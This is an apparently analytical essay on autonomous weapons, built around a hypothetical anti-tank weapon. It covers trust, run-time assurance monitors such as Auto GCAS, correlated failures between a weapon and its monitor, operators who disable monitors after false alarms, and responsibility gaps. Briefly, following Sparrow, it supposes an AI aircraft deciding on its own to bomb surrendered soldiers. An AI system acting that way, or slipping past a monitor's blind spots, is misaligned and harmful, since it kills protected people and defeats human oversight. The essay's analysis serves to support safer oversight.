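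For a weapon that people supervise, Miracchi would ask which events between the decision to engage and the strike are likely enough that people need the power to intervene. In the valley, a commander could ask the same question about each gap. A ceasefire is unlikely to begin during a five-minute attack, so the commander might reasonably accept that risk without a radio. The risk is greater over a whole day, so the commander should then want the coded message.

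The definition is only as strict as the standard of permissibility, and Miracchi expects societies to disagree about that standard. One disagreement is over whether people may release an autonomous weapon without knowing which particular tank it will strike. Nobody who releases one knows this, and no detector could close that gap. Horowitz and Scharre's conditions allow the release, but Amoroso and Tamburrini's default does not. Miracchi proposes that states negotiate common standards without assuming that Western values should decide them.

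Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a report for UNIDIR, argues that conflict constantly produces data unlike those used in development, so autonomous systems are certain to fail in ways that nobody can predict. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a 2020 video in which a sensor company demonstrated software that could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Soldiers can watch for such an error if testers have found it, but otherwise they may have no reason to doubt the machine until after the shooting.

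Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, note that it may be impossible to hold people responsible for a technical failure that they could not specifically have foreseen. Yet everyone knows that all autonomous systems sometimes fail, which may itself be a reason to expect harm. The second point is stronger for a commander deciding whether to attack, because a commander who can't predict how the weapon will fail can still ask how many people would be within its reach when it did.

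A short timer and a small area therefore matter even for a weapon with excellent confidence estimates. They limit the damage from mistakes the weapon makes at 99.9% confidence, when its software detects no gap and so triggers none of the responses in the table.

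## Can trust be handed to an automatic control system?

A commander who releases the anti-tank weapon has probably never read its code, checked its confidence estimates or tested its sensors on a harvester. The commander therefore has to trust the weapon with whatever the time and area limits do not settle. McFarland (2022), in *Reconciling Trust and Control in the Regulation of Autonomous Military Systems*, found that states discuss people's capacity to ensure specific behaviour, and that relying on trust in the system is "almost absent" from their discussions. But people trust machines anyway, and some engineers propose going further and letting one automatic system supervise another.

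### Trusting a rifle and trusting a comrade

*Trust but Verify* (Roff and Danks, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of trust. One depends only on whether something is predictable and reliable, and it suits any piece of equipment. The other, interpersonal trust, depends on understanding what someone values and believes and how they tend to act. Soldiers need interpersonal trust in one another because no training covers every situation they will meet. A soldier who knows that a comrade would never abandon a wounded friend can predict what the comrade will do in a situation new to both of them.

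Roff and Danks argue that soldiers can't base their trust in an autonomous weapon on either its predictability or an understanding of its priorities. A truly autonomous weapon will not be predictable enough in the changing conditions of war for soldiers to trust it as they trust a rifle. Soldiers also have no way to learn its priorities, and it may not have anything like human beliefs or desires. In their slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call this paradoxical because more autonomy leads to less trust. In an interview with Increment, *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the example of a robot ordered to clear a room of hostile forces. The person giving the order doesn't know how the robot will move through the room or whom it will treat as hostile.

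They suggest three changes, which an army could combine. It could give each weapon a specialised handler, as military dogs have. It could train the machine together with its unit, from boot camp or on low-stakes missions. It could also change how it develops and buys weapons, so that everyone involved understands them.

Roff and Danks are concerned with machines that respond to shifts in context and plan beyond their immediate task. The anti-tank weapon only compares signals with a profile, so a commander can trust it much like a rifle, on the kinds of ground where testers measured it. When a beet harvester arrives, the commander no longer has a basis for that trust and can't rely on knowing the weapon's values, because it has none. For a weapon this simple, Roff and Danks's argument is mainly a reason to use it only where the test results apply.

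Their division also leaves out a kind of trust that armies depend on every day. A pilot who takes off in an aircraft serviced by a stranger knows nothing about the mechanic's values or record, but knows that the air force trains its mechanics, inspects their work and punishes negligence. Most of a commander's trust in a weapon is of this kind, so it is justified only to the extent that the institution is reliable.

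### Trust that matches performance

*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to a system, while trustworthiness is the system's actual competence, given its authority and what its actions could cause. Trust is *calibrated* when people rely on the system as much as its performance justifies. People who trust a system too much use it where it is unsuitable, and those who trust it too little reject one that would have helped.

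Trust has to match performance in each set of conditions, not just on average. In the anti-tank weapon's test report, the weapon misidentified one harvester in 100 with all sensors working, but one in 20 with a failed microphone. A commander who assumes a rate of one in 50 throughout is too cautious in the first case and too trusting in the second, which puts farmers at risk.

People often adjust their trust for poor reasons. Hobbs and colleagues write that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly after any error. They cite a study in which a pilot said that a single mistake would probably make pilots turn a system off. But overworked operators may rely on a machine they don't trust, so an army can't conclude from heavy use of a weapon that its soldiers trust it, let alone that it deserves their trust.

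Experiments give only modest support for showing operators how confident the machine is. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2020 study in which displaying confidence helped people calibrate their trust but did not by itself improve the decisions that people and machine made together. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' confidence in their own decisions fell only slightly, from about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high to about 5.6 when it was low. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people answering questions with its help switched answers. It also cites a medical study in which showing confidence did improve diagnoses, so the effect probably depends on the task and the users.

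Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw an AI's prediction, then an explanation of it. The experimenters told them the AI had been right about 76% of the time. With the prediction, participants got 49.8% right, which was much better than their first answers but far below the AI's record. With the explanation, they got 48.8% right, while their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. The participants who were most confident at the start were the least likely to accept a prediction that contradicted them.

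*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* also describes a 2022 study which found that presenting an AI as more confident than it was could make its users more accurate, because it encouraged them to follow its advice. Exaggerating confidence on a weapon's display would be dangerous, because the operator's veto matters most when the machine's confidence should have been low.

None of these experiments involved weapons, but they suggest that showing only "97%" on a screen will not produce calibrated trust. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites evidence that people rely on AI more appropriately when an explanation shows where and why the AI might fail. An explanation such as "No sound data, and never tested on tracked farm machines" would give the operator something to check.

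### From the commander to the developer

A commander trusts an operator to enter the right settings. The operator trusts the testers' report, and the testers trust the developer's word that the software they tested is the software in the weapon. But trust doesn't automatically pass along this chain. Even a very careful operator may know nothing about the threshold, which came from a manual.

Trusting one person justifies trusting another person's claim if the first person checked the claim and passed on the conditions under which it holds. Testers who drove a harvester past the sensors 358 times have checked the developer's claims about harvesters. An operator who only read their report has not checked those claims, but can still pass on the report's warnings accurately.

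Warnings are easily lost as people pass them on. If each of the three handovers, from developer to tester to operator to commander, has a 90% chance of preserving the warning about harvesters, the commander has about a 73% chance (0.9³) of hearing it. Attaching the testers' one-page summary to the weapon would remove some of these handovers.

The people in the chain also want different things. Hobbs and colleagues list several groups that must trust a system, including its proponents, the engineers and testers, the operators, and those who want its results. Proponents have the strongest motive to call a weapon ready, so their confidence should count least unless someone independent has tested the weapon.

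Armies already have a routine for checking whether subordinates have understood an order. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, describe two briefings that subordinates give their commander. In a confirmation brief, they restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back brief, they explain in detail how they will carry it out and what could go wrong. Madison and colleagues connect the lack of face-to-face briefings at Nasiriyah in 2003 with the confusion in which an American A-10 attacked a Marine unit.

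The anti-tank weapon can't restate an order, but the operator could give the back brief in its place. The commander might ask what the weapon will do if a tracked harvester arrives after twenty minutes. If the operator doesn't know, they have found a gap in the operator's understanding of the weapon before the aircraft takes off.

Such answers go out of date when the software or the enemy changes. According to *Principles into Practice*, the British defence policy JSP 936 requires continuous assessment of AI systems throughout their life cycles.

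### The weapon's handler

One way to shorten the chain is to have the same person follow the weapon from training to repair. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) develops the handler idea that Roff and Danks had raised, using the combat assault dog as a model. A dog's mind is opaque, and it may act against its handler's wishes, yet armies trust dogs in war because handlers know them well. Wood wants the people responsible for opaque AI systems to see themselves as handlers of a partner that may misbehave, instead of users of a tool.

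Wood starts from research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people ordinarily use "trust" to cover four qualities. *Performance trust* concerns whether something is reliable and capable, and *moral trust* concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A machine can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a weapon that holds fire near civilians may be less reliable at striking targets but more ethical. Wood therefore rejects any single score for trustworthiness.

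A handler would join the system during its training, learn what data it was trained on, watch its mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, an officer could order the handler to use the system, but the handler would have to judge whether that was lawful and refuse if the danger to civilians was too great. Afterwards the handler would help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining. Wood argues that this makes it clear who is responsible for what the system does. The handler's role would also help fill a gap in Wood's case for limits set in advance, where Wood requires a competent user but says little about how anyone becomes one.

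Wood admits that the analogy between dogs and machines is imperfect. A fault can spread across a network of machines, but a dog's mistake can't spread that way. Dogs can be sincere, and it is unclear how a machine could be. Soldiers' attachment to machines can also be dangerous. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot, which defeats the purpose of sending a robot.

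A more serious difficulty is that familiarity can produce too much trust. Wood observes that owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. Wood takes this to show that trust comes from familiarity, but concedes in a footnote that owners are not always as good as the psychologist at predicting their animals' behaviour. Wood also wants handlers to have technical knowledge, which helps, but their "gut feelings" still need testing against results.

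A dog handler sees those results constantly, whenever the dog pricks up its ears, hesitates or bites the wrong person. The anti-tank weapon gives no such signs after release, and if it destroys a harvester, days may pass before anyone finds the wreck. A handler who has sent out fifty weapons and heard of no mistakes may feel that they know the weapon, even though nobody has checked for mistakes.

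What a handler learns about one weapon applies to every copy with the same software, whereas two dogs from one litter may behave quite differently. But after a software update, the handler is in effect working with a new weapon that looks exactly like the old one.

The most useful parts of the proposal don't depend on the analogy. Someone who has tried hard to fool the weapon and has the authority to refuse to release it would protect the valley's farmers, even without thinking of the weapon as a partner. But unless the weapon has a radio, this person can do little after release, and a machine must catch anything that goes wrong in the air or in the field.

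### A machine that can overrule a person

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. Around the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

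Hobbs, Mote and colleagues use this rescue to introduce *run-time assurance* in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). A primary controller, which may be a person or complex software, does the job, while a simpler mechanism checks the state of the system and each command before the command takes effect. Safe commands pass through unchanged. If a command would take the system past a safety limit, the mechanism alters it or hands over to a backup controller. Engineers try to prove that the mechanism works whatever the primary controller does.

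The limit has to leave room for the rescue. Suppose an aircraft is at height *h*, descending at speed *v*, and the backup manoeuvre can reduce the descent by *a* every second. It will lose *v*²/(2*a*) of height before it levels out, so it is safe only while

*h* > *v*²/(2*a*).

At 900 feet per second, with *a* at 130 feet per second squared, the manoeuvre uses about 3,100 feet. An aircraft at 4,000 feet has 900 feet to spare, which is one second. An aircraft at 2,000 feet has not hit anything yet, but nothing can save it. The monitor must therefore act at the last point from which recovery is possible, with a margin for the time it takes to roll level. (The real system has to allow for the shape of the terrain and the path of the aircraft, which this sum leaves out.)

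Engineers can update the complex software without repeating the proof, because it doesn't depend on the primary controller. This is attractive for the anti-tank weapon, whose recognition tests may have to start again after each update. Hobbs and colleagues caution that run-time assurance is meant to increase confidence in safety, not to justify using a primary controller that nobody has reason to trust. They also warn that the guarantee is invalid if the real system differs significantly from the mathematical model.

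Auto GCAS has a good record. Between 1992 and 2004, the US Air Force lost 34 F-16s and 24 people in crashes where a pilot flew into the ground, according to an official quoted by DefenceTalk. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). The system entered service in 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. A company executive repeated those figures when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2 December 2026). Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy's Super Hornets and Growlers will get it too.

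Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, and calculating a success rate from a list of rescues would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, but that is a claim about capability, not a count of actual outcomes. Even so, an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has little chance without it, and it was tested extensively before entering service. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries in one test series. If every recovery worked and the conditions were typical, these results would rule out failure rates above about one in 530 at 95% confidence.

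The system's authority is also narrow, since the pilot hands over only one decision, for a few seconds, in one kind of emergency. According to Air Combat Command, the system is designed to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision, and Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override it.

### The ground and the farmer

An engineer might try to put a similar monitor in the anti-tank weapon, with the rule "do not attack a civilian" in place of "do not hit the ground". The backup action would be simpler than a fighter's pull-up because the weapon only has to hold fire, but the difficulty would be in deciding when to do so.

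Auto GCAS combines satellite navigation with a digital map that shows where the ground is. Instruments measure the aircraft's height and speed well, and physics determines where it will be in three seconds. No one is trying to hide the terrain. Since almost no pilot wants to fly into a mountain, the question of whether a collision might be justified hardly ever arises. Cummings, in Technology and Society, distinguishes automated systems, which apply clear, repeatable rules to unambiguous sensor data, from autonomous ones. By this distinction, Auto GCAS is about as purely automated as a life-saving machine can be.

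No instrument measures whether someone is a civilian. A person's legal protection can depend on what they are doing, and it can change within seconds, as when a tank crew surrenders. Nobody can know in advance where every civilian will be. In *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) identify the lack of "actionable and unambiguous requirements" as a significant bottleneck for verifying autonomous systems. Cools and Maathuis (2024) reviewed 45 studies in *Trust or Bust* and report that attempts to translate rules of engagement and the law of war into software have mostly failed, and that no practical method can reproduce the judgment that proportionality requires.

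Engineers can still write rules that resemble the one about the ground. A monitor could block any shot outside the permitted grid square, after the hour is up, with a sensor missing, or within 300 metres of a farmhouse marked on the map. Run-time assurance suits these limits well. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly dealt with matters such as collisions and staying on the road. It extends the method to higher-level commands by checking whether a vehicle can still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its budget, all of which a computer can also calculate.

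But the 300-metre rule is a proxy for the duty to spare civilians, so the monitor might enforce it perfectly and still allow a shot at a family on the road 400 metres away. People have to judge before release how well the rule fits that duty in this valley on this morning.

### Two checks with the same blind spot

In the case of the family on the road, the army would need a monitor that, like the weapon, recognises things from imperfect data. Such a monitor will make mistakes, but two imperfect checks together might seem to make an excellent one.

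Suppose the weapon wrongly decides to attack one harvester in 100, and the monitor misses one in 100 of those errors. If the failures are independent, the pair attacks

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one harvester in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of the weapon's errors come from something that blinds the monitor as well, such as a harvester that also looks like a tank to the monitor. Among 10,000 harvesters, the weapon makes 100 errors. Ten of them blind both systems and all ten get through. Of the other 90, the monitor misses one in 100, or 0.9. The total is 10.9, about eleven times as many as before.

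In general, if the weapon's error rate is *p*, the monitor misses a share *m* of ordinary errors, and a share *c* of errors blinds both, the pair attacks harvesters at the rate

*p* × (*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*).

| Share of errors that blind both | Harvesters attacked per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 11 |
| 1 in 2 | 51 |
| All | 100 |

Improving the monitor barely helps when most of the errors it misses are shared ones. If it missed only one ordinary error in 1,000, the total in the one-in-ten case would fall from 10.9 to 10.1. Halving the shared errors while keeping the original monitor would reduce the total to about 6. A third check with the same blind spot would not save those ten harvesters either.

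Auto GCAS also works because it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the pilot. A pilot can black out, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on something else, but none of these affects a terrain map. A second classifier can fail for the same reasons as the first if it uses the same radar, microphones and training data. An army would do better with a monitor that uses a thermal camera and another team's software to answer a different question, such as whether there are people outside the vehicle.

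A weapon and its monitor can fail for the same reason even if they use different equipment, so testers have to measure how often they fail together. This requires testing the monitor on harvesters that the weapon has already misidentified, because results from ordinary harvesters don't show how often the monitor catches the weapon's errors. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100 of those errors, it must catch 299 of them without a miss. A weapon that errs once in 100 passes will take about 29,900 passes to produce that many errors. Testers would need almost exactly as many passes to show an error rate below one in 10,000 for a single weapon with no monitor. They can find errors faster by searching for harvesters that the weapon misidentifies, but those harvesters may not be typical of the valley.

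The monitor will also sometimes block shots at real tanks. If it does so often, soldiers may disable it. In their work on trust, Hobbs and colleagues cite research in which frequent false alarms led pilots to deactivate critical alarms. A rate measured with the monitor running no longer applies once the monitor is switched off.

A commander who hears that the weapon and its monitor together attack one harvester in 10,000 should therefore ask whether testers measured that rate on the pair or someone multiplied the separate error rates of the weapon and the monitor. If someone multiplied them, the commander should plan for the weapon's own rate of one in 100 and set the timer accordingly.

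## Would delegation to a machine that rarely erred still be wrong?

Suppose testers measure the anti-tank weapon and its monitor together and confirm that they attack only one harvester in 10,000, a lower rate than any human force achieves. Farmers in the valley would be safer with this weapon than with soldiers. Many critics would still oppose it. Some think nobody could fairly be held responsible when it does hit a harvester. Others think that using such weapons wrongs even enemies who are correctly identified, or that it would make war more common and less merciful.

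### Who can fairly be blamed?

The argument about blame comes from Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), which is older than Article 36's paper of the same name. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal, but Sparrow concludes that nobody can be held responsible for the aircraft's attack.

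The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong people, in which case the army accepted that risk. They also built it to learn and choose for itself, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander ordered the mission, but the more the machine chooses its own targets, the less the commander controls what it does. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved us, so that we would owe it something if we punished it and it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control them but are too immature to take the blame.

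Sparrow argues that a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, an army treats its enemies "like vermin", and the relatives of the dead never learn who killed them or why. The army could still blame the commander, but that would be unfair.

The argument fits Sparrow's aircraft much better than the anti-tank weapon. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon's autonomy means only that people can't always predict what it will do, the commander is responsible for it, as for an artillery shell that lands in the wrong place. A weapon that compares signals with a fixed profile is autonomous only in this sense. Sparrow also accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, but objects to weapons that make it "typically impossible" to hold anyone responsible for the casualties.

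### Sharing out the responsibility

Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that armies already divide responsibility among people at different levels of command. If a machine operates within that hierarchy, its creators and its civilian and military superiors can answer for what it does. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance, even with no other causal link to the machine's actions. Since this person volunteers, Sparrow's complaint about unfairness is weaker, and the victims' relatives have someone to hold responsible. But a minister who resigns over a death nobody could have prevented accepts a penalty for a wrong he or she did not commit.

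Miller (2025), who would ban off-the-loop weapons, describes a form of joint responsibility. In one example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, a drone crew studies close-up pictures of him, their commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each is responsible for their own part and shares responsibility for the death, because they acted together towards a common end. An army can write each person's duties into their job beforehand. A tester who never included a harvester in the tests would then have failed a stated duty. Miller also sees grounds for holding a whole military unit criminally liable, possibly including members who only failed to stop or report the others, with heavier punishment for commanders.

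This is a good answer when several people each did something slightly wrong, like an engineer who told nobody about the harvesters and a commander who never asked. It is less helpful when everyone did their job. Miller argues for joint liability at least where the outcome was avoidable. Punishing a unit for an outcome its members could not have avoided would repeat the unfairness that worried Sparrow.

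Wood denies that there is much of a gap to close, arguing that all outcomes are still the doing of the people who use machines to extend their will. In a reply to the philosopher Isaac Taylor, Wood (2024) adds that in almost all cases at least one person is obviously responsible for deploying the weapon and for everything that follows.

However, a commander can be the author of a death without being to blame for it. The commander in the valley can tell a farmer's widow who released the weapon, why, and what precautions they took. That meets much of Sparrow's demand, part of which is that relatives should know who was responsible and what their reasons were, but it doesn't give the widow anyone to punish.

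### When failures become rare

A more reliable weapon kills fewer people by mistake, but it can also make a larger share of those deaths nobody's fault. Suppose an early version of the weapon attacks 100 harvesters in every 10,000. Investigators trace 80 of these attacks to faults that someone knew about or should have found, such as a badly set threshold. The other 20 come from combinations of frost, mud and engine noise that no reasonable tester would have tried. Engineers then correct all of those faults. The weapon now attacks 20 harvesters in every 10,000, and nobody is at fault for any of these attacks, so the share of blameless attacks has risen from 20% to 100%.

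It would be odd to prefer the early version because it left more people to punish. Human forces also kill people without anyone being at fault, and American investigators found no negligence after a Patriot crew shot down the British Tornado. Sparrow's argument does support a duty to give an account of each death. The state could name the person who authorises each release, investigate every wrongful strike, and compensate the victims' families without requiring proof of fault.

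Peter Asaro, a philosopher who studies military robots, says the US military could sue the supplier of a bad product but a wrongly targeted victim has "no real legal recourse", according to the Future of Life Institute. He also says commanders feel less responsible for systems as they become more sophisticated and less predictable. If that is right, naming the responsible person before the launch would do more good than looking for one afterwards, because it might change how carefully the commander checks beforehand.

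### Chosen by description

The dignity objection concerns people the weapon may lawfully attack, so even a perfect record would not answer it. A weapon aimed at soldiers needs a profile of them. Miller gives the example of a rule to shoot only at weapon-carrying bipeds in light blue uniforms that are not close to other bipeds. Anyone who matches the profile may die without any human having considered them. Critics say that this reduces people to data, and that even those who may lawfully kill them owe them more. Miller adds that a machine can follow only physical stand-ins for moral ideas such as innocence, because no sensor can detect innocence itself.

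People can also send a weapon after a particular individual. Miller's two examples of targets that people might choose before a mission are Osama bin Laden and all enemy combatants in a given area. In the first case, people have judged one man by what he did, and the machine would only have to recognise him. In the second, they have judged a category, and the machine uses its sensors to determine who belongs to it. A machine hunting a named man would still rely on measurements of his face and could kill someone who looked like him, but at least a person would have considered whether the named man should die.

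Soldiers also kill people because they fit a description. An infantryman who fires at an enemy uniform usually knows nothing else about the person wearing it, and the law permits this because it lets armies attack combatants for belonging to the enemy's forces. Killing by description therefore can't by itself be what makes delegation to a machine wrong. But the infantryman may notice a reason to stop that the description leaves out, such as a man dropping his rifle to drag a friend out of the fire.

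Older weapons often remove that chance as well:

| Weapon | What people choose | Who is killed |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle | A person they can see | That person, if the shot hits |
| Artillery | A place and a moment | Whoever is there when the shell lands |
| Long-range missile | Usually a building or vehicle | Whoever is inside or nearby |
| Anti-personnel mine | A place | Whoever steps on it, perhaps years later |
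| Autonomous weapon aimed at people | A description, a place and a period | Whoever matches the description |

If dignity required someone to consider each person killed, it would rule out most artillery, and few critics want to go that far. An autonomous weapon at least spares people who don't match its target profile, while a shell kills everyone within reach. Gunners do choose the moment of the attack and often know who is there, but that difference concerns how recent the commander's knowledge is, and a short limit on how long the weapon can operate would reduce it.

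The comparison with mines gives the critics more support. Sparrow thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody who uses them takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed. Anyone who agrees has reason to object to an autonomous weapon that lies in wait for people, even if it distinguishes soldiers from civilians far better than a mine does.

Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), concedes that the argument from respect is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a tool soldiers use, what counts as respect for an enemy depends largely on convention. Sparrow thinks this still justifies a prohibition. *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (Oxford Uehiro Centre, 2017) takes the opposite view and concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". That description is more accurate for a weapon as simple as the one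 in the valley. But conventions can still bind people. Armies rightly forbid soldiers to mutilate corpses, for example, even though it causes the dead no pain.

The strength of the remaining objection depends on the target. A system that shoots down only missiles raises no concern about human dignity unless it mistakes an aircraft for a missile. The anti-tank profile describes a vehicle, and the crew die because they are inside it, as sailors die when a torpedo sinks their ship. The weapon does not classify people, although it gives the crew no chance to surrender. The objection applies in full to a profile of people, which describes their bodies, clothes or behaviour.

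### Wars that cost less to start

A weapon that kills fewer civilians in each war can still do harm by making wars more frequent. Governments hesitate to fight partly because voters dislike seeing their own soldiers killed. Sparrow says the wish to avoid such casualties is one of the main reasons militaries are interested in uncrewed aircraft. If a new weapon cuts civilian deaths per war to a tenth, a government that fights ten times as many wars will kill as many civilians as before, and more soldiers may die.

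No one knows how much autonomous weapons would make it politically easier for governments to go to war. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones already let governments attack without risking a pilot, so autonomy might make it only a little easier. Fear of casualties also keeps governments out of some wars they should fight, such as a war to stop a massacre.

Sparrow expects competition to make restraint harder. Weapons that wait for human approval are slower and depend on radio links, so once one country can do without approval, others will have a powerful incentive to follow. A government might adopt an autonomous weapon for its accuracy, then relax the limits that kept it accurate because a rival had fewer.

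An error rate also leaves out mercy, because killing a lawful target does not count as an error. The poet Robert Graves, who served in the First World War, recalled seeing a German soldier bathing behind the lines. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to a sergeant, who shot the German. A machine with a correct target profile would shoot every time, as the sergeant did. Soldiers may also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, whereas a machine will carry out any order its software accepts. A government that feared its soldiers would refuse might value the machine for that reason.

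But soldiers' feelings also lead them to kill. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could comply with the law of war better than people do, because they don't have to protect themselves and don't act out of anger or panic. An army that uses such robots can keep some human restraint by letting the person who releases the weapon refuse, but it loses the mercy that depends on seeing the enemy at the last moment.

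### The civilians a better weapon would save

If the weapon really is more accurate, acting on these objections can mean more civilian deaths. Suppose an army has to stop the column, and expects to kill ten civilians if it shells the valley but only one if it uses the autonomous weapon. If it refused the weapon to protect the tank crews' dignity, or to make blame easier to assign, nine more civilians would die. Their families could fairly ask why the manner of an enemy's death mattered more than whether their relatives lived.

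The premise is not far-fetched. Sparrow reports that by 2007 critics had argued that weapons able to tell civilians from military targets would be morally superior to "dumb" ones. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, by ICRAC, which wanted people to have full awareness of the target area, raises the question of whether a machine might sometimes discriminate as well as a human or better.

But an army with such good recognition software could usually put it in a weapon that waits for a person's approval, so shelling is not the only alternative to full delegation. If that person has separate information and uses it mainly to stop attacks, the supervised weapon will kill fewer civilians than the autonomous one. In that case, the software saves the nine lives whether or not a person must approve each attack. The humanitarian case for full delegation therefore holds only when approval would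 come too late, the enemy would jam the link, or the person would do more harm than good.

Missile defence is often such a situation, and hardly any of the objections apply to it. A tank column in a jammed valley may be another. The humanitarian case there outweighs the worry about blame, provided the state accounts for every death and the commander has no better way to stop the column. Setting a number of saved lives that would outweigh the objection to a weapon that selects people would be false precision, but a small improvement in accuracy would not be enough.

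### Asking nine publics

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, May 2026) reports a survey on six military uses of AI. The polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 adults online in each of nine countries between 28 January and 2 March, with quotas for age, gender and region. Respondents rated each use from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The most autonomous use was an AI-controlled defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". Respondents also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

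| Country | AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | AI destroys enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide on life and death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
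| China | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain, and that gap was within the margin of error. Other things being equal, respondents who were one standard deviation above average in how much benefit they saw in AI overall rated the system 0.74 points higher. Those who were one standard deviation above average in moral opposition to lethal autonomy rated it only 0.17 points lower.

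The last two columns look contradictory. Respondents agreed strongly that machines should never decide on life and death, yet on average they did not reject a machine that destroys enemy units by itself. The words "defence system" and "enemy units" may have made them think of missiles and vehicles. Some may also believe, like Wood, that people who switch on such a system have already made the decision. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

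The averages may also overstate support, because people with stronger moral objections were more likely to give no rating at all. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. The sample leaves out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where many people have direct experience of these weapons or of the wars in which armies use them.

Public opinion can show a government what its voters will tolerate. If respect for enemies depends partly on convention, as Sparrow suggests, public opinion is also some evidence of what that convention is. It cannot show that a practice is right, since a majority may approve of a weapon that wrongs the people it kills, who were not among those polled. The survey also had no question about a machine that rarely errs. To learn what people think of such a machine, researchers would have to tell respondents how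 many civilians would die under human and machine control, then ask whether they still wanted a person to decide.

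## Which conditions do governments accept?

Suppose a government wants to buy the anti-tank weapon after tests show that, with its monitor, it attacks only one harvester in 10,000. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the government has to satisfy the general law of war, which for many states includes a legal review of any new weapon. Some governments add their own conditions, such as the United States, which has a directive that binds its armed forces. The ICRC has proposed stricter rules for every country, and in September 2026 a UN expert group agreed on a non-binding text. These texts have much in common on testing, but they differ on whether people can finish exercising control before releasing the weapon.

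### The American directive

The Pentagon's 2023 directive doesn't ban any kind of autonomous weapon. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and most of its other conditions concern the machine. It requires realistic tests and obliges engineers to make unintended attacks unlikely and to limit the damage from any that happen. Trained operators must have controls they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate. A weapon must break off its attack or request instructions if it cannot keep to its limits, but the directive doesn't require anyone to be able to recall it after launch.

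Senior officials decide whether a weapon meets these conditions. Some weapons are exempt from their review, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent, although lawyers must still examine the weapon. Because the directive is internal policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without congressional approval. The 2023 definitions were still in use in July 2026, when Just Security argued that they needed an update.

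### Judgment or control?

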